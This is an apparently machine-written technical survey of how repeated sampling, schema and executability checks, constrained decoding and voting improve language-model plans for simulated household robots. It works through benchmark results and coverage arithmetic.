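# Improving language-model plans by sampling, checking and voting, without retraining

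## Plans, sampling and the household benchmarks

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a request and a description of a room, it can write a plan for a household robot, which is a list of actions to carry out in order. The plan may be wrong, and a second run on the same request may well produce a different one. Sampling, checking and voting uses this variation. The user runs the model several times, discards the outputs that a robot could not use, and picks one of the rest by vote or by score. The model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, do not change. The obvious alternatives are to use a single output without checking it, or to train the model further on the task, which is called fine-tuning.

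Suppose a model runs six times on the request "put the milk in the fridge", producing six candidate plans. The first lacks a closing bracket, so no program can read it. The second sends the milk to an "icebox", but the robot's list of objects contains only a "fridge". In the third, the robot picks up the milk, walks to the fridge and puts the milk in without opening the door. The fourth runs without errors but leaves the milk on the worktop. The last two have the same correct steps: walk to the milk, grab it, walk to the fridge, open it, put the milk in, close the door. They differ only in the order in which they list the fields of each action.

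A schema check, which tests whether an output parses and uses only the permitted fields, actions and objects, removes the unreadable plan and the icebox plan. An executability check, which tries every step in order, usually in a simulator, removes the plan that fails because a door is shut. Three candidates remain. A short program then converts them into a canonical form, in which outputs with the same meaning look the same. The two correct plans become identical and beat the worktop plan by two votes to one. If three of the six candidates had left the milk on the worktop, the same procedure would have returned the wrong plan. Only a goal check, which tests whether the state reached after the plan satisfies the goal, would have caught that error, and it needs a formal statement of what the user wanted.

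### Greedy decoding and temperature

Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. A decoding rule picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it has only one possible output for each prompt.

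Greedy decoding need not return the most probable text. Say a plan can begin with "walk" (probability 0.6) or "open" (0.4), and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after "walk" and 0.9 after "open". The complete texts then have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.36, and greedy decoding returns the less likely one. Structured output adds another problem, because a list of goals means the same in any order, but each order is a separate text with its own share of the probability. *Structured Self-Consistency* (Xu, Huang and Zhang, 2026) starts from the observation that one wants the meaning with the highest total probability, summed over all the ways of writing it. Greedy decoding produces only one text, but drawing several samples and counting how often each meaning appears gives a rough estimate of these totals.

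To sample is to draw the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities. The temperature T controls how far the draws depart from the most probable tokens. It replaces each probability pᵢ with

qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

If three tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent at T = 1, they have roughly 69, 26 and 5 per cent at T = 0.7, and 78, 20 and 2 per cent at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100 per cent, which is why greedy decoding is also called "temperature zero". One unusual draw early in the text can change everything after it, because the model computes each token from the text so far. If a candidate plan happens to open the fridge before fetching the milk, its later steps will continue from an open fridge. This is why the same model gives different plans for the same prompt on different runs.

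### Why a plausible plan fails

Embodied planning is planning for a real or simulated body that has to act in a physical space. Researchers mostly test it in simulators. A household simulator lists objects, their states (the fridge is closed) and their relations (the milk is on the table), and has a fixed set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can run, and effects, which hold afterwards.

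Models learn from human writing, and people leave out whatever the reader can supply. *NeurIPS 2025 Foundation Models Meet Embodied Agents Challenge* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for milk. Nobody adds that one must walk to the fridge, open the door and have a hand free, yet a simulator needs all of this spelled out. Such omissions can lead a model to get the goal wrong as well as the steps. In tests described in *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), every model asked to "serve a meal" put the chicken on the table instead of on a plate, as the correct goal required, because people say "put the chicken on the table".

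Other plans fail because of their wording or syntax. *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) lists several examples from an early attempt to run free-text plans. "I first walk to the bedroom" does not fit the template for walking, "microwave the chocolate milk" matches no known action or object, and "open TV" should have been "switch on TV". Xu and colleagues note that a missing bracket is as damaging as a bad idea, because a plan that does not parse cannot run.

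Li and colleagues sort the failures automatically, and their scheme maps well onto the checks in the milk example. Parsing errors, invented names and the wrong number of arguments count as grammar errors, and a schema check can find them. The rest appear only when the plan runs. The sorting program tests each action in a set order:

- If the object lacks the property that the action needs, as when a plan opens a shelf, the result is an affordance error.
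- If the effect already holds, as when a plan switches on a lamp that is on, the plan has an additional step.
- If a precondition fails and has never held during the run, the plan has a missing step. Releasing a book that the robot never grasped is an instance.
- If the precondition held earlier and has since lapsed, the steps are in the wrong order. Here the robot did grasp the book, but put it down before the release.

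An early mistake can invalidate every later step, so longer plans tend to fail more often. If each step independently had a 95 per cent chance of being right, a nine-step plan would be entirely correct about 63 per cent of the time and a fifteen-step plan about 46 per cent. Real errors are not independent, so these figures indicate only the direction of the effect.

A plan can also run to the end without accomplishing its task. Huang and colleagues point out that a program that makes the robot wander around the house is highly executable but mostly useless.

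### The Embodied Agent Interface

Earlier tests of language-model planners tended to report only the share of tasks completed, which does not show whether the model misread the request, invented an object or forgot a door. Li and colleagues built the Embodied Agent Interface benchmark to separate these causes of failure. It tests the language model on four tasks, one at a time, while existing data or conventional software supplies the rest.

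The benchmark runs on two simulators. VirtualHome represents everyday activities as short programs built from 42 actions such as walk, grab and switch on. Li and colleagues annotated 338 instructions for it under 26 task names, including "wash hands", "change TV channel" and "pet cat", and the reference plans average 8.76 steps. BEHAVIOR contributes 100 longer activities, which use 30 actions and average 14.6 steps. Installing a modem takes three steps and preparing a salad takes 34. BEHAVIOR goals often contain quantifiers. With two apples and two jars, "an apple in every jar" has two correct arrangements. The average BEHAVIOR goal has more than 4,000, so correct candidates can disagree with one another in a vote.

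The benchmark expresses goals in linear temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on sequences of events, so that one notation covers both simulators. Each goal is a series of required actions followed by a set of conditions on the final state. The actions are necessary because some tasks, such as petting the cat, leave the room looking the same as before.

| Task | Input | Output | Metric |
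|---|---|---|---|
| Goal interpretation | Starting state; request in English | Symbolic goal | Precision, recall and F1 against annotated goals |
| Subgoal decomposition | Starting state; symbolic goal | Ordered list of intermediate states | Execution success and task success |
| Action sequencing | Starting state; symbolic goal; rules of the available actions | Ordered list of actions | Execution success and task success |
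| Transition modelling | Starting state; symbolic goal; names and parameters of actions | Preconditions and effects of each action | F1 against annotated rules; planner success |

Goal interpretation turns "put the milk in the fridge" into something like inside(milk, fridge). Scoring compares the predicted conditions with the annotated ones. Precision is the share of predicted conditions that are correct, recall is the share of correct conditions that the model predicted, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R). Suppose the annotated goal is that the milk is inside the fridge and the fridge is closed. The model predicts that the milk is inside the fridge, the fridge is open, and the robot is holding the milk. One of the three predictions is correct, and it matches one of the two annotated conditions, so precision is 0.33, recall is 0.50 and F1 is 0.40. Li and colleagues found that models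 often make this kind of error, listing intermediate states as part of the final goal, such as an open freezer for the task "drink".

In action sequencing, the model is given the symbolic goal and must write the steps, which the simulator then runs. Execution success is the share of plans that run to the end without error, and task success is the share that reach the goal. Subgoal decomposition uses the same two measures, but its output is a list of states (the robot holds the milk, the fridge is open, the milk is in the fridge), which a simulator can't execute. A breadth-first search, which tries short action sequences before longer ones, therefore finds actions that lead from each state to the next. If several sequences fit, the benchmark reports the best score. Subgoal scores are somewhat lenient because the search fills in steps that the model left out.

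In transition modelling, the model writes rules for what each action requires and what it changes, using PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. To soak a rag, for example, the robot must hold it, stand next to the sink and have the tap on; afterwards the rag is soaked. The benchmark compares the model's rules with rules that experts wrote. It also gives them to a conventional planner and counts a success if the planner finds any plan that reaches the goal. One weakness of the planner test is that a missing precondition makes planning easier, and Li and colleagues report that the resulting plans are often infeasible in the actual environment.

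These differences determine which checks a builder can use. A builder can run a proposed action sequence in a simulator before committing to it, but a proposed goal contains nothing to execute. The schema check still applies to goals, but it can't distinguish a misread request from a correctly read one, so the builder must rely on the vote or a scorer to catch misreadings.

The newest official version of the benchmark comes from a 2025 contest at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Bao and colleagues, who organised it, kept the four tasks and both simulators and added a hidden test set of 4,745 instructions, with six new scenarios, so that entrants could not tune their systems to the answers. The model scores in the 2024 paper are now out of date; one fine-tuned contest entry reached 98 per cent task success on action sequencing in BEHAVIOR. The benchmark is still easier than a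 real kitchen, because the model receives a complete and accurate written description of the scene and every valid action succeeds. Bao and colleagues say future versions should add complications such as slipping objects and jamming doors.

### From arithmetic answers to household plans

The vote comes from work on school arithmetic. In 2022 the usual way to get a language model to reason was chain-of-thought prompting with greedy decoding. Worked examples in the prompt led the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) instead sampled 40 outputs per question at temperatures of 0.5 to 0.7, discarded the reasoning and kept the most common answer, a method they called self-consistency. The idea is that a problem has many valid routes to its one correct answer, while mistaken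 routes tend to lead to different answers. The method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K, a set of word problems, from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent. The models are long superseded, so the figure is mainly of historical interest, but the method needed no training data or second model, and it spread quickly.

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the model's probability for that output, averaged over its length. This made almost no difference (74.1 per cent), because right and wrong outputs had very similar probabilities.

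That result bears on a choice Huang and colleagues made in the same year. They asked models of the GPT-3 generation for VirtualHome plans, drew several samples and kept the one with the highest mean log probability, which ranks outputs exactly as the length-averaged weight does. Today this would be called best-of-N, which means sampling N candidates and keeping the one a scorer rates highest. Here the scorer was the model's own probability. If that probability does not separate right answers from wrong ones in arithmetic, its use for choosing plans is doubtful, though the arithmetic result does not prove that it fails there too.

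Their main contribution was a repair step. At each point in the plan, they sampled several phrases for the next action and scored every action VirtualHome allows by its closeness in meaning to each phrase, plus a weighted term for the phrase's probability. They added the highest-scoring action to the prompt, so that the model wrote the next step after a valid one. If no action scored high enough, the plan ended. The share of executable plans rose from 18 to 79 per cent, again a historical figure, but human judges rated the repaired plans correct less often. Replacing a phrase with the closest allowed action guarantees a legal step, but sometimes not the step the plan required. Discarding a faulty candidate avoids this harm, provided that better candidates exist.

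Huang and colleagues ran only one plan per task in the simulator, arguing that repeated attempts would reveal information about the environment that a planner should not have. Later work has mostly dropped this restriction. Comparisons of results therefore need to account for whether a system could use the simulator while choosing its plan, since the simulator gives it information that a single greedy answer lacks.

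For several years, voting was hard to apply to plans. Wang and colleagues had themselves noted that self-consistency applies only where the answer comes from a fixed set, and that extending it to open-ended text would require a good measure of agreement between outputs. Arithmetic answers can be compared directly, but two good plans may fetch the milk and open the fridge in different orders. Xu and colleagues supplied such a measure for the four tasks of the Embodied Agent Interface. Their procedure draws five candidates at temperature 0.7 and passes each through a function that either returns a canonical form or marks the candidate as invalid. It discards the invalid candidates, finds the most frequent canonical form, and returns the first candidate that had it, in the model's original wording. They tested it on VirtualHome with two small open models of seven billion parameters each, and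 reported better overall scores than greedy decoding on all four tasks.

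## Drawing the candidates

Drawing candidates involves five choices: the temperature, the number of candidates, one model or several, one prompt or several, and whether each candidate is a whole plan or a single action. All five affect coverage, the probability that at least one of N candidates is correct. Coverage limits how well later checking, voting or scoring can work, because these steps can only select from the candidates drawn.

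### Temperature

At temperature zero (greedy decoding), a model returns the same output every time, so five candidates are no more useful than one. A higher temperature produces varied candidates but also causes errors on tasks that greedy decoding would get right. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured both effects in four open models of up to 20 billion parameters, using questions in programming, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs. They typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Almost every question followed one of two patterns. On some, the chance of success was 100 per cent at temperature zero and fell as the temperature rose. On the others, it was zero at temperature zero, rose to a single peak and then fell, so the models could solve these questions only by sampling at a higher temperature.

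The best temperature depends on how many candidates the builder plans to draw. Orly and colleagues define the hardness of a question as H = −1/ln(1 − p), where p is the chance that one draw succeeds; H draws then give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. An extra draw helps most on questions whose hardness equals the number of draws. Much easier questions get solved anyway, and much harder ones stay unsolved at any temperature. With five candidates, the temperature should suit tasks that a single draw solves between 3 and 47 per cent of the time, especially those near 18 per cent, since tasks outside that range hardly matter.

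Mixing several temperatures in one batch is mostly unnecessary. Orly and colleagues found that the best possible mixture beat any one fixed temperature by about 10 per cent at some number of draws, but had only a small advantage over a single temperature tuned to that number. Their analysis assumes that one correct candidate is enough, as it is when a reliable check can find it. A vote needs the correct answer to be the most common one, so the temperature with the best coverage may be too high for voting.

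### How many candidates

Suppose that every draw is correct with the same probability p and that the draws are independent. One draw fails with probability 1 − p, and all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N. Therefore

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N

*Think Twice, Act Once* (Singhi, Bialas and colleagues, 2026) provides data to test this formula on household tasks. In its system, called VEGAS, a small fine-tuned model uses the robot's camera images to propose several next actions, and a trained verifier picks one. The paper reports coverage, or how often at least one proposed action was correct, on LangR, a set of household instructions in the Habitat simulator. The coverage for two candidates gives p ≈ 0.435, and the rest of the equal-p column follows from that value.

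| Candidates | Measured | Equal p | Beta distribution | Three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.681 | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.683 |
| 4 | 0.794 | 0.898 | 0.799 | 0.796 |
| 10 | 0.894 | 0.997 | 0.897 | 0.895 |
| 100 | not measured | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.910 |

The formula is badly wrong once there are ten candidates. It predicts that all ten will miss in about one case in 300, but they all missed in about one in nine.

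The most likely reason is that some decisions are much harder than others. Suppose one draw succeeds 90 per cent of the time on half of the tasks and 10 per cent of the time on the other half. The average is 50 per cent, and at that rate the formula gives 99.9 per cent coverage with ten draws. Actual coverage would be 83 per cent, because all ten draws would fail on about 35 per cent of the hard tasks. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that whenever difficulty varies, the formula with p set to the average success rate gives an upper limit on coverage.

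They also work out coverage when success rates follow a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The chance that all N draws fail is then B(α, β + N) / B(α, β), where B is the beta function. Setting α = 0.8 and β = 0.7 gives the fourth column of the table, which is within 0.005 of every measured value. A close fit to three points is almost guaranteed with two adjustable parameters, so it doesn't establish that success rates follow a beta distribution. It does show that unequal difficulty is enough to explain the shortfall.

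Under this model the failures shrink roughly as N^(−α), a result that *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) also derives. With α = 0.8, each halving of the failures multiplies the number of draws needed by about 2.4. If all problems were equally hard, each halving would take only one or two extra draws.

Extrapolating the curve is also unreliable. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that n attempts per task only partly determine coverage beyond n, however many tasks the benchmark has. For example, the last column of the table assumes that the model always solves 46 per cent of the decisions, solves another 45 per cent with probability 0.29 per draw, and never solves the remaining 9 per cent. These assumptions limit coverage to 91 per cent. They fit the LangR figures as well as the beta distribution does, but the two coverage estimates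 differ by seven points at a hundred candidates.

The simulator doesn't record which actions are correct, so Singhi and colleagues had another language model, OpenAI's o3, judge them. If o3 wrongly rejects a good action, it will probably reject it in every candidate for that decision, which would flatten the curve just as real difficulty does. It may also accept wrong actions, since they trained the proposing model on reasoning examples that o3 wrote. The figures are also for single actions. Coverage of whole plans will normally be lower, because one candidate has to get every step right.

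### One model or several

The same unevenness weakens votes. The usual way to express this is the effective number of votes,

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

where r is the mean pairwise error correlation, a measure of how far two candidates tend to be right or wrong together. The formula comes from survey sampling, where people in one household resemble each other. If each candidate is right with probability s, the number of right answers among N independent candidates has variance Ns(1 − s). Correlation adds r·s(1 − s) for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs, so the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (N − 1)r, and the candidates carry correspondingly less information. Eight votes at r = 0.3 count as 8/3.1, or about 2.6. However many votes one adds, the total never exceeds 1/r, here 3.3.

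Bay and Yearick warn that the formula is exact only for estimating a model's accuracy. It doesn't give the coverage or the chance that a vote is right, so "2.6 votes" is best read as a rough caution. In their five separate runs of a small model on 500 mathematics problems, with 256 attempts per problem in each run, the pooled correlation was about 0.40. Nearly all of it came from differences in difficulty between problems, and repeated attempts at any one problem behaved as independent draws. Drawing more plans from the same model therefore doesn't make its hard tasks easier, but different tasks might be hard for another model.

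Different models tend to fail on many of the same tasks. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates by small models. Errors correlated at 0.906 between two draws from the same model and at 0.591 between draws from different models, so thirty models were equivalent to about 1.65 models with independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the correlation higher among accurate models and among models that share a developer or an architecture, which are the models a builder would most naturally combine.

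A vote across models can do worse than the best model alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 84.3 per cent accuracy for a vote of fifteen models and 90.5 per cent for the best one. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but models that failed chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. Choosing models that differ from one another helps somewhat. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups picked for diversity gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks, though the largest reduction was 4.3 questions in a hundred.

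All of these are question-answering tests, and results could differ for household plans. A builder with a small set of solved tasks can count how often all the models fail on the same task. Pairwise correlations can't replace this count because, as *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out, the same correlations are compatible with different rates of joint failure. If the joint failure rate is much lower than the best model's own failure rate, a second model is worth having, as long as some check or scorer can recognise its correct plans.

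### One prompt or several

Another method, which uses fewer resources, is to keep one model and vary the instructions, hoping that different approaches produce different mistakes. In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) tried this in the third AI Mathematical Olympiad, which has 50 olympiad-level problems and a five-hour limit on one graphics processor. The system drew eight attempts per problem from the open model gpt-oss-120b at temperature 1.0 and took a vote weighted by the model's confidence. With one prompt, it solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs, with a range of 34 to 42.

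Nitarach then wrote three other prompts, which told the model to start from small cases, to work backwards, or to classify the problem first. Using these for three of the eight attempts scored 40, and so did using them for five. An equal mixture of all four prompts scored 38. Using only one of the new prompts for all eight attempts gave 37, 39 and 36. A prompt that told the model to write code first scored 41 on its first run, then 38 and 34.

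Most of these results come from single runs, and all of them fall within the baseline's spread. They don't support Nitarach's conclusion that more variety steadily lowers the score, since the two milder mixtures scored slightly above the baseline average. They do show that no variation reliably helped. The choice of model had a much larger effect. The smaller gpt-oss-20b, also with eight attempts, averaged 31.0 over three runs. With 32 attempts, its score fell to 26 because the time limit left less time for each attempt.

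Nitarach's explanation is that sampling at temperature 1.0 had already removed the correlation between attempts, based on 19 estimates of it that were all negative. Those estimates are uninformative because the accuracy and the correlation are both calculated from the same N attempts at one problem. The result is then always −1/(N − 1), which is −0.143 for eight attempts and −0.5 for three. This error does not affect the scores.

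The result also applies only to voting. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) explains why the method of selection matters. In best-of-N with a good scorer, a prompt that occasionally produces the right answer is useful even if most of its output is wrong, but in a vote it mainly adds wrong votes. For household plans, varied prompts should therefore help more where a simulator can test each candidate against the goal than where the builder has to rely on agreement among candidates.

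### Whole plans or single actions

A candidate can be a complete plan, as in the milk example, or a single action. With single actions, the system samples several versions of the next action, chooses one, carries it out, and samples again from the new situation, as VEGAS does.

Selecting among candidates at each step is attractive because small gains per step add up over a long plan. If steps succeed independently, raising each step's success rate from 95 to 98 per cent raises that of a ten-step plan from 60 to 82 per cent. Drawing two whole plans at 95 per cent per step, with a selector that always recognises a correct plan, would do about as well, at 84 per cent. Drawing two proposals per step with an equally perfect selector would reach 97.5 per cent with the same number of generated actions, because a good third step no longer has to occur in the same candidate plan as a good seventh.

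Selectors make mistakes, though, and one that works step by step has to judge each action before its consequences are known. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, prove that step-by-step selection does no harm under one condition. On average, over the situations the agent actually reaches, the chosen action must leave at least as good a chance of success as the model's ordinary choice would, assuming the model carries on as usual afterwards. A selector that prefers plausible but wrong actions can break this condition, and in a ten-step task it has ten chances to choose one.

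The options also differ in what they demand of the environment.

| Method | What the environment must provide |
|---|---|
| Choose among whole plans without running them | A description of the starting state |
| Run every whole plan, then choose | N copies of the environment, or a reset after each run |
| Choose each action before running it | An observation after each action |
| Try out several actions at each step, then choose | A way to save and restore the state at every step |

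A simulator can meet all four requirements. A real kitchen can't be copied or reset, so only the first and third rows apply there. The first is weaker if anything unexpected happens, because the robot is committed to a plan it made before starting. This hardly matters in the Embodied Agent Interface, where nothing unexpected happens.

Bhandari and colleagues tested the third option on 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer terminal. One model proposed several actions at each turn and a second model picked one. Success rose from 47.5 to 55.2 per cent for a weaker proposer with eight candidates, and from 73.3 to 77.9 per cent for a stronger one with four. Two candidates gave almost no improvement. The runs used 3.6 to 8.7 times as many tokens as the baseline, even though the agents needed 40 to 50 per cent fewer turns. The selector was always the more capable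 model, so some of the gain may come from using a better model.

In *Agent-Editing World Model*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on six benchmarks covering web search, terminal work and programming. Each approach produced three candidates, and the same model selected among them in both cases.

| Agent | Single attempt | Best of 3 actions at each step | Best of 3 whole attempts |
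|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 28.5 | 35.1 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34.5 | 38.9 | 38.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 42.2 | 45.4 | 45.6 |

Choosing among whole attempts and choosing each action perform about equally well on average, but the results differ by kind of task. Choosing among whole attempts did better on both web-search benchmarks for all three agents. Choosing each action did much better for the two smaller agents when they had to build a software repository from its documentation, scoring 33.4 against 27.3 for one and 42.1 against 32.5 for the other. One possible reason is that the job is long, and a whole attempt rarely goes right throughout.

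Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, ran 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated home in which the agent reads and writes text. With DeepSeek-V4, a fixed plan succeeded on 55.6 per cent of tasks and a plan that the model revised after each step on 63.3 per cent. When the agent ran about three different plans separately and a judge picked the best outcome, success reached 91.8 per cent. Much of that gain comes from having several tries. When the researchers gave an agent without a plan three attempts and the same judge, the gap narrowed, but the several-plans method still led by 12 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model. Gemma-4 did not benefit from several plans, succeeding on 49.5 per cent of tasks with them and 51.5 per cent with one fixed plan.

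The step-by-step agent in that comparison proposed only one action at a time, so the experiment did not compare sampling several whole plans with sampling several candidates for each action. It does show how much a household agent can gain from running every plan before choosing one, which requires an environment that can be reset for each plan.

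## Checking the candidates and discarding failures

Some candidates will be unusable no matter how the builder samples them, and an ordinary program can find many of these without calling a language model again. The schema check comes first and tests parsing, fields and names in that order, followed by the executability check and then the goal check. Each test needs more information than the one before it, and a candidate that fails one test does not go on to the next.

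### Five checks on one request

Suppose the request is again "put the milk in the fridge" and the model has produced four new plans.

| Plan | Parses | Right fields | Permitted names | Every step can run | Reaches the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the "grab" step has no object | yes | no | – | – | – |
| B: puts the milk in the "icebox" | yes | yes | no | – | – |
| C: never opens the fridge | yes | yes | yes | no | – |
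| D: sets the milk down on the worktop | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

This check needs only a standard parser for the output format, which is usually JSON, a notation of nested brackets and named fields. The parser catches missing brackets and outputs that stop halfway. All four plans pass, but an empty list would too. A parser can reject a good plan because the model opened with a polite sentence or wrapped the JSON in formatting marks. A few lines of code can strip these first, though Xu and colleagues instead told the model in the prompt not to write them.

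The field check compares the output with a schema that lists each step's required fields and the kind of value each may hold. Plan A fails because grabbing takes one object and its grab step has none. Demirhan and Zadrozny (2026), in *LLM-Based Control for Simulated Physical Reasoning*, found unparseable outputs and missing fields most often when the output was long and deeply nested, as in subgoal lists and transition models.

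The name check needs the list of permitted actions and the list of objects in the room. It stops plan B. Plan C passes, because "fridge" is a real object and putting something in it is a legal action. With a list of object properties, the same program can also reject an attempt to open a table. Demirhan and Zadrozny suggest replacing a near miss with the closest permitted name when only one fits, and asking the model again when several do. That would fix plan B, but it risks substituting a legal step for the right one, as the 2022 repair experiment showed.

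The executability check needs the starting state and the rules of each action, but no graphics or physics. The program keeps a list of facts about the room. For each action, it confirms that the preconditions are on the list, then updates the list with the action's effects. After three steps of plan C, the robot is standing by the closed fridge and holding the milk. The fourth step requires an open fridge, so the run stops there. Planning researchers have a standard program for this check called VAL, which works on plans written in PDDL. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) notes that most pipelines built on language models use VAL to filter or repair plans or to clean datasets.

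Plan D runs without error, so only a goal check can reject it. The check compares a formal goal, here inside(milk, fridge), with the facts that hold when the plan ends. It misses anything the goal leaves out, so a plan that leaves the fridge open will pass if the goal does not mention the door. For tasks such as petting the cat, the program must also search the list of actions.

### Which checks each benchmark task allows

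| Task | Parsing, fields, names | Executability | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal interpretation | Yes | No, there is no plan | No, the goal is the output |
| Subgoal decomposition | Yes | Yes, once a search has found actions between the states | Yes |
| Action sequencing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transition modelling | Yes, including PDDL syntax | Only by giving the rules to a planner | Only under the model's own rules |

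In goal interpretation, a form check can detect a contradiction, such as a fridge that is both open and closed, but it cannot detect a misread request.

Even when the output is a plan to be run, checking its form does not ensure that it will run successfully. Xu and colleagues filter out malformed JSON, invalid PDDL and invented actions before voting. They write that this ensures an executable output, but fewer than half of the action sequences their procedure chose ran to the end, because the filter does not test preconditions.

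For transition modelling, a builder can use the benchmark's planner test to filter candidates. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2025), in *Planning in the Dark*, applied such a test to many candidates. They sampled several versions of each action's rules and combined them freely, so N versions of each of M actions gave N^M complete sets. They calculate that the chance of having at least one usable set can rise from below 0.0001 per cent with one model instance to over 95 per cent with several. Because a usable set may still describe the actions wrongly, they add a filter that compares each rule with its English description.

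### Discarding, regenerating or constraining

Discarding invalid outputs is the simplest way to ensure valid form. If each draw has a 60 per cent chance of being valid, five draws leave three candidates on average, and about one request in a hundred ends up with none. Discarding wastes the text of the invalid draws and leaves fewer candidates for the vote. Regenerating means drawing again until enough candidates are valid, and getting five takes 8.3 draws on average. If the prompt stays the same, the valid candidates come from the same distribution under both methods, and only their number differs.

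Demirhan and Zadrozny's entry in the 2025 Embodied Agent Interface contest relied on regeneration, without fine-tuning. It used GPT-4.1 for BEHAVIOR and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini for VirtualHome. If an output did not parse or lacked a required field, the program sent the prompt again with an instruction to correct only the structure. It did not check names or preconditions, and unsupported actions and objects missing from the scene remained common. The entry came 18th of 50 with a score of 57.92, averaging 68.88 on BEHAVIOR and 46.96 on VirtualHome.

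The experiments did not include a run without regeneration, so the score does not show how much regeneration contributed. The paper attributes the gap between the simulators to the environments, but the simulator with the weaker results was also run with the weaker model. The paper recommends, but does not implement, checking structure first, then names, then symbolic rules, such as that a door cannot be both open and closed.

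Constrained decoding prevents invalid outputs instead of discarding them afterward. The builder supplies a grammar that defines every permitted output. Before the model picks each token, a checker blocks all tokens that could not lead to a permitted output. The grammar can include the action names and the scene's object list as well as the brackets, in which case it replaces all three form checks.

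Constrained decoding and discarding invalid outputs can give different results. Suppose the permitted objects include "fridge" and "ice tray". The model starts the object's name with "ice" 70 per cent of the time, usually as the start of "icebox", and with "fridge" 30 per cent of the time. After "ice", the grammar permits only "tray", which the model would otherwise choose 1 per cent of the time. Constrained decoding therefore produces "ice tray" in 70 per cent of outputs. Without the constraint, the model produces "ice tray" with probability 0.007 and "fridge" with probability 0.30, so about 98 per cent of the outputs left after discarding contain "fridge".

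Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that the constraint cannot lower the probability of the right answer if the grammar permits that answer and the prompt, format and preceding reasoning stay the same. At each step, the constraint divides the probability of a permitted token by the total probability of all permitted tokens, which is at most 1, so its probability cannot fall. In the example, "fridge" stays at 30 per cent. The proof compares constrained decoding with a single unconstrained output. It does not cover discarding failed outputs and drawing again, which did much better here.

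Experiments disagree on whether constrained decoding lowers the quality of answers:

- Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, gave six open models questions in mathematics, science and logic. Asking for a format such as JSON cost 3.9 percentage points of accuracy on average, and enforcing it cost another 1.6. Three newer closed models lost almost nothing when asked for a format, but one of them, gpt-5.4-nano, lost 59 points in mathematics under enforced XML.
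- *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the reverse for 200 school arithmetic problems. Asking for JSON cost little or even helped, while enforcement cost 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B.
- Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models with the same prompt and format on both sides. Constrained decoding matched or beat free generation, with gains of up to 17.4 per cent, mostly from ruling out impossible answers and not from fixing brackets.

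Whether the constraint also covers the model's reasoning may explain much of the disagreement. The proof takes the reasoning as given and constrains only the answer. A grammar that applies from the first token also constrains the reasoning, so the proof no longer holds. The second experiment had switched off the models' separate reasoning stage. In Lee and colleagues' tests, letting a model reason in free text and constraining only the final output recovered most of the loss. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) reports that a free draft followed by a constrained answer raised a one-billion-parameter model's score from 15.2 to 39.0 per cent on arithmetic problems with strict JSON. A builder of household plans should do the same, although none of these tests involved plans.

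Parsing the output afterwards is still worthwhile. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2026) reports that several optimised implementations let invalid outputs through or block valid tokens.

Constraints can also reflect what the robot can do at a given moment. *Grounded Decoding* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2023) multiplied the language model's probability for each token by a score for how feasible the resulting command was in the current scene. On simulated table-top tasks of matching blocks to bowls, success rose from 35 to 60 per cent with greedy decoding. The method needs a second model that can score unfinished commands, which few builders will have.

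### How often an accepted candidate is right

A check is sound if it never accepts a wrong candidate. With a sound goal check, any passing candidate is correct, so voting adds nothing. The builder can stop at the first pass, and the chance of success equals coverage. The benchmark's action sequencing task allows this because its input includes the symbolic goal. But the benchmark grades answers with the same test, so a system that uses the test to choose among candidates is reporting its coverage. Outside the benchmark, a model usually derives the formal goal from the request, and a goal check cannot detect whether the model misread it.

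Most other checks accept some wrong candidates. Let p be the share of candidates that are correct, t the share of correct ones that the check accepts, and f the share of wrong ones that it accepts. Take 100 candidates with p = 0.3, t = 1 and f = 0.5. The check accepts all 30 correct candidates and 35 of the 70 wrong ones, so 30 of the 65 accepted candidates are correct, or 46 per cent. In general,

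chance that an accepted candidate is correct = pt / (pt + f(1 − p))

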